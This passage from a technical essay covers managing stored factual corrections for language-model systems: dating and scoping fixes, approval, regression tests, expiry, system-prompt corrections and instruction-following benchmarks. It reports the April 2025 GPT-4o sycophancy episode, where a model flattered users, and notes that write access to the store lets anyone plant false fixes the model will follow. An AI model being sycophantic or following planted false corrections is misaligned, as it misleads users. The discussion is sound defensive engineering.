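true from ≤ t < true until,

and if the question falls within the stated scope.

| Question asked in October 2026 | Time it concerns | Fix that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Acme? | now | September | Lind |
| Who ran Acme in June 2026? | June 2026 | March | Ruiz |
| Who ran Acme in 2015? | 2015 | neither | Hale, from the model's own knowledge |
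| Who runs Acme Canada? | now | neither | whatever the model knows about the subsidiary |

A simpler rule, "the newest fix wins", would give "Lind" every time and get only the first question right. It would also fail if somebody entered an old fact late. If a colleague stored the March appointment again in October, that entry would be the newest and the rule would give "Ruiz" instead. Each fix therefore needs both the date the fact became true and the date someone stored it.

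Software can easily compare the dates once it has worked out which time the question is about. If the question doesn't mention a time, today's date is a sensible default. Alternatively, the operator can write the dates into the fixes and give the model both: "Ruiz was Acme's chief executive from March to August 2026" and "Lind has been Acme's chief executive since September 2026". The two statements no longer contradict each other, and together they also answer "Who succeeded Ruiz?". The model may still misread the dates, so a tester should check some questions about the past.

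The operator should therefore keep the March fix and give it an end date. Deletion is for fixes that were never true.

A fix's stated scope helps only if the system can tell whether a query falls within it. Hazoom and colleagues argue that a fix limited to "portal v8.2" becomes irrelevant when a later version replaces v8.2, but the old fix may still match a query like "Who can reset passwords?", which doesn't mention a version. The system could look up which version the customer runs and filter out fixes for other versions. Hazoom and colleagues treat outdated entries as a general retrieval problem and leave it outside their study.

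### Approving and testing a fix

Hazoom and colleagues' system publishes a new fix only after an administrator or knowledge owner at the customer approves it. The system stores each fix with the complaint, the question that led to it, the corrected answer, the time, the customer and a designated owner. If the fix later causes a wrong answer, the owner can check the complaint to see whether the correction was false or the system applied it too widely.

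Customers can also choose automatic publication, which is faster but removes the only person who might notice that the complaint was mistaken. The language model that screens the feedback can't replace that person, because it checks whether the feedback contains enough information for a reusable fact, not whether the fact is true. It agreed with human reviewers about whether there was enough information in 96.7% of 200 cases.

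In CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues hold new moderation cases in a separate log that doesn't affect live decisions. If a sample from a batch falls short of the required 95% agreement, the batch stays in the log for correction. Before a case enters the library, the team also sets the case's similarity threshold by testing how many violations it helps catch and how many safe posts it wrongly flags.

Checking a sample of the labels makes sense when up to 16 cases vote on each post. A batch of 1,000 that barely passes could contain about 50 wrong labels, but correct cases would outvote many of them. However, a false fix about Acme's chief executive may be the only entry the system retrieves, so someone should approve every factual fix individually.

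Each fix also needs regression tests, which an operator reruns after a change to check that everything still works. For the Acme fix, these would include the stored question, a few paraphrases, a question about a consequence and two or three near misses, each with its expected answer. Iterative Nugget Optimization already tests the original question and new paraphrases, so an operator would mainly have to add the near misses. When someone adds a fix, the operator should also rerun the tests for the fixes closest to it, because the new entry may outrank those neighbouring fixes. After a change to the model, the embeddings or a threshold, the operator should rerun the tests for every fix.

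The tests should use the live system with every component switched on. Singh's inactive relation check showed that it may be hard to tell from the scores when a component is off.

### Expiry and removal

Neither the customer-support system nor CaseLaw gives its entries an expiry date. An operator could set a review date for each fix based on how quickly the fact tends to change. The name of a company's chief executive might need checking every three months, while the name of an old film's director needs no further checks.

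If the owner misses the review of a factual fix like the Acme one, it is better to leave the fix active and keep reminding the owner. Switching it off would return the model to "Hale", which is certainly wrong, while "Ruiz" may still be right. But a notice about a temporary outage should switch off automatically, because the model's ordinary answer will be right again once the outage is over.

Some changes, such as a new moderation policy, affect many entries at once. CaseLaw's moderators can find the affected cases by using representative posts as search queries. They update the stored reasons along with the labels, and keep a versioned record of the changes and a list of the affected cases.

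Removing a retrieved fix is technically simple. In INLAY, deleting the row removes the edit completely. But other stored entries may depend on the same fact. For example, a sentence about where Acme's chief executive studied goes out of date when Ruiz leaves, even though it doesn't name Ruiz. Each dependent entry should have a link to the fix it came from.

The original source can cause a similar problem. Hazoom and colleagues add new entries instead of editing the customer's documents, because those documents are the official source and changing one sentence could break a longer procedure. But the faulty document then stays in the search results beside the fix, and if someone later updates the document, the fix may become outdated. The fix's record should name the document it corrects, so that the owner can deal with both together.

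### When a new model arrives

A new model version may already give the right answer without a fix. To find out, a tester can run each fix's questions with and without it.

| Answer without the fix | Answer with the fix | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | keep the fix |
| right | right | switch the fix off and keep its tests |
| wrong | wrong | check whether the retrieval or the model failed |
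| right | wrong | switch the fix off and check its date |

The expected answers can also be out of date. If the new model has learned about Lind and the expected answer is still "Ruiz", the test will mark a correct answer as wrong. A person should check a reliable source before deciding which is out of date.

The tests are worth keeping after the fix is switched off, because a later version of the model can get a question wrong that an earlier one got right. The operator can then check that the old fix is still true and switch it back on.

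A model's developer can also add stored corrections to the data for the next training run. Neither Hazoom and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which ones. The best candidates are probably errors that many users meet and facts that are unlikely to change. A chief executive's name is a poor candidate because the trained answer would become outdated when someone else took the job. The developer should leave each correction's test questions out of the training data. Otherwise the model may pass by remembering the questions, and the test won't show whether the correction carries over to other wordings. The correction should stay in the store until the new version of the model passes the test without it.

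### Corrections in the system prompt

An operator can also write a correction into the system prompt. This needs no retrieval, but the model sees the line with every query.

OpenAI used this kind of correction for the sycophancy problem of April 2025, two days after it finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update and shortly before it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI says it aimed to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it doesn't report how well the change worked. Willison (2025) called it a temporary fix on his blog.

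A system prompt was a sensible place for this correction because excessive agreement can appear in a conversation about anything, so no list of problem queries would have covered it. The Acme error appears in a tiny share of conversations, and a line about it in the system prompt would be irrelevant to all the others. If an operator had 1,000 such corrections of 25 tokens each, putting them all in the system prompt would add 25,000 tokens to every query, while retrieving the five closest would add 125.

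A line in a system prompt needs the same documentation as a retrieved fix, including the reason for it and the condition for removing it. After OpenAI restored the older model, a line meant to restrain the newer one may no longer have had a purpose. OpenAI didn't say in its account whether it removed the line.

In the same account, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to the model had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. These were changes to training, but stored fixes can also pass their tests separately and fail together. One of the suspected changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users may likewise complain about correct but unwelcome answers, which is another reason for a person to approve each fix.

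OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. Its automated tests generally showed good results and trial users liked the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company has since been adding sycophancy tests and now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

Each line in a system prompt can also make the others harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, were always present, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked each rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed all their rules, with each figure based on 160 essays.

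| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Some decline is inevitable as rules are added, because a model that follows each rule independently with probability p follows all n with probability pⁿ. Sonnet's 75% on 20 rules implies a p of about 98.6%. At that rate, it would have followed all 80 rules in about 32% (0.75⁴) of the essays. It never did, so if its failures were roughly independent, its compliance with individual rules must also have fallen. Part of that drop may come from the task, since it is hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay. The paper is a single-author preprint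 and has not been peer reviewed.

Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) combined up to 12 constraints from a set of 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, satisfied all of them less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct their answers or take the best of five attempts let them handle only one or two more constraints.

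With eight constraints, the models satisfied an average of 40.7% of the individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of cases. Vasileva explains the gap by arguing that failures are nearly independent. Independence alone doesn't explain the pooled figures, because multiplying the average across eight constraints gives 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%. The figures also combine strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

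A model can follow an instruction much less often when it is given others as well. In an older result from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed a rule about the number of characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five other instructions, those rates fell to 20% and 2%.

Another test seems to show the opposite. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, a 2025 benchmark, asked models to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. With all 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes an informal repeat in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, made the lists longer. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists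 of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at about 750.

The improvement is real, but Arize measures the share of words included, while Eliav and Vasileva also count complete successes. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50. Including a word is also one of the easier instructions to follow. Vasileva found that with each added constraint, compliance fell about twice as fast for requirements about structure as for requirements about words. Arize acknowledges that its test doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long list.

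These tests are closest to a system prompt full of general instructions on tone and format, since every rule applied to every answer. A list of 80 corrected facts is easier because a typical question needs at most one of them, though the model still has to find the right one. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests a similar skill by asking models to apply the rules in a written policy. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built for content moderation, scored 23.6% with the whole policy in its input and 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time. The leading general-purpose models had less trouble with the full policy.

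This is a good argument for showing a small model only the relevant fixes, and a weaker one for large models. It does not account for the risk of retrieving the wrong fix, because the one-at-a-time test went through every rule.

The best place to put retrieved fixes has to be found by testing, since it can differ between models. Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. It made no clear difference for Sonnet.

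### Access to the store

Anyone who can write to the store can change the model's answers for every user whose query matches. Jeripity Venkata's tests suggest that the model will usually follow a false fix too, so it offers little protection. Changes to the store should therefore be controlled as strictly as changes to the software.

Many people should be able to propose a fix, but only a few should be able to approve one, and a second person should review any fix the approver wrote. Automatic publication weakens this separation because anyone whose feedback passes the filter can, in effect, write to the store of fixes. If several customers share a model, each needs its own store so that one company's correction can't appear in another's answers.

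The operator also needs two logs. One should record every addition, edit, approval and deletion, with the person and the time, and keep the earlier text so that the operator can restore it. The other should record which fixes the system showed the model for each answer. With both logs, an investigator can trace a wrong answer to the fix behind it, the person who approved that fix and the other answers it may have affected. The logs and the original complaints may contain customers' private information, so the operator should also limit who can read them.
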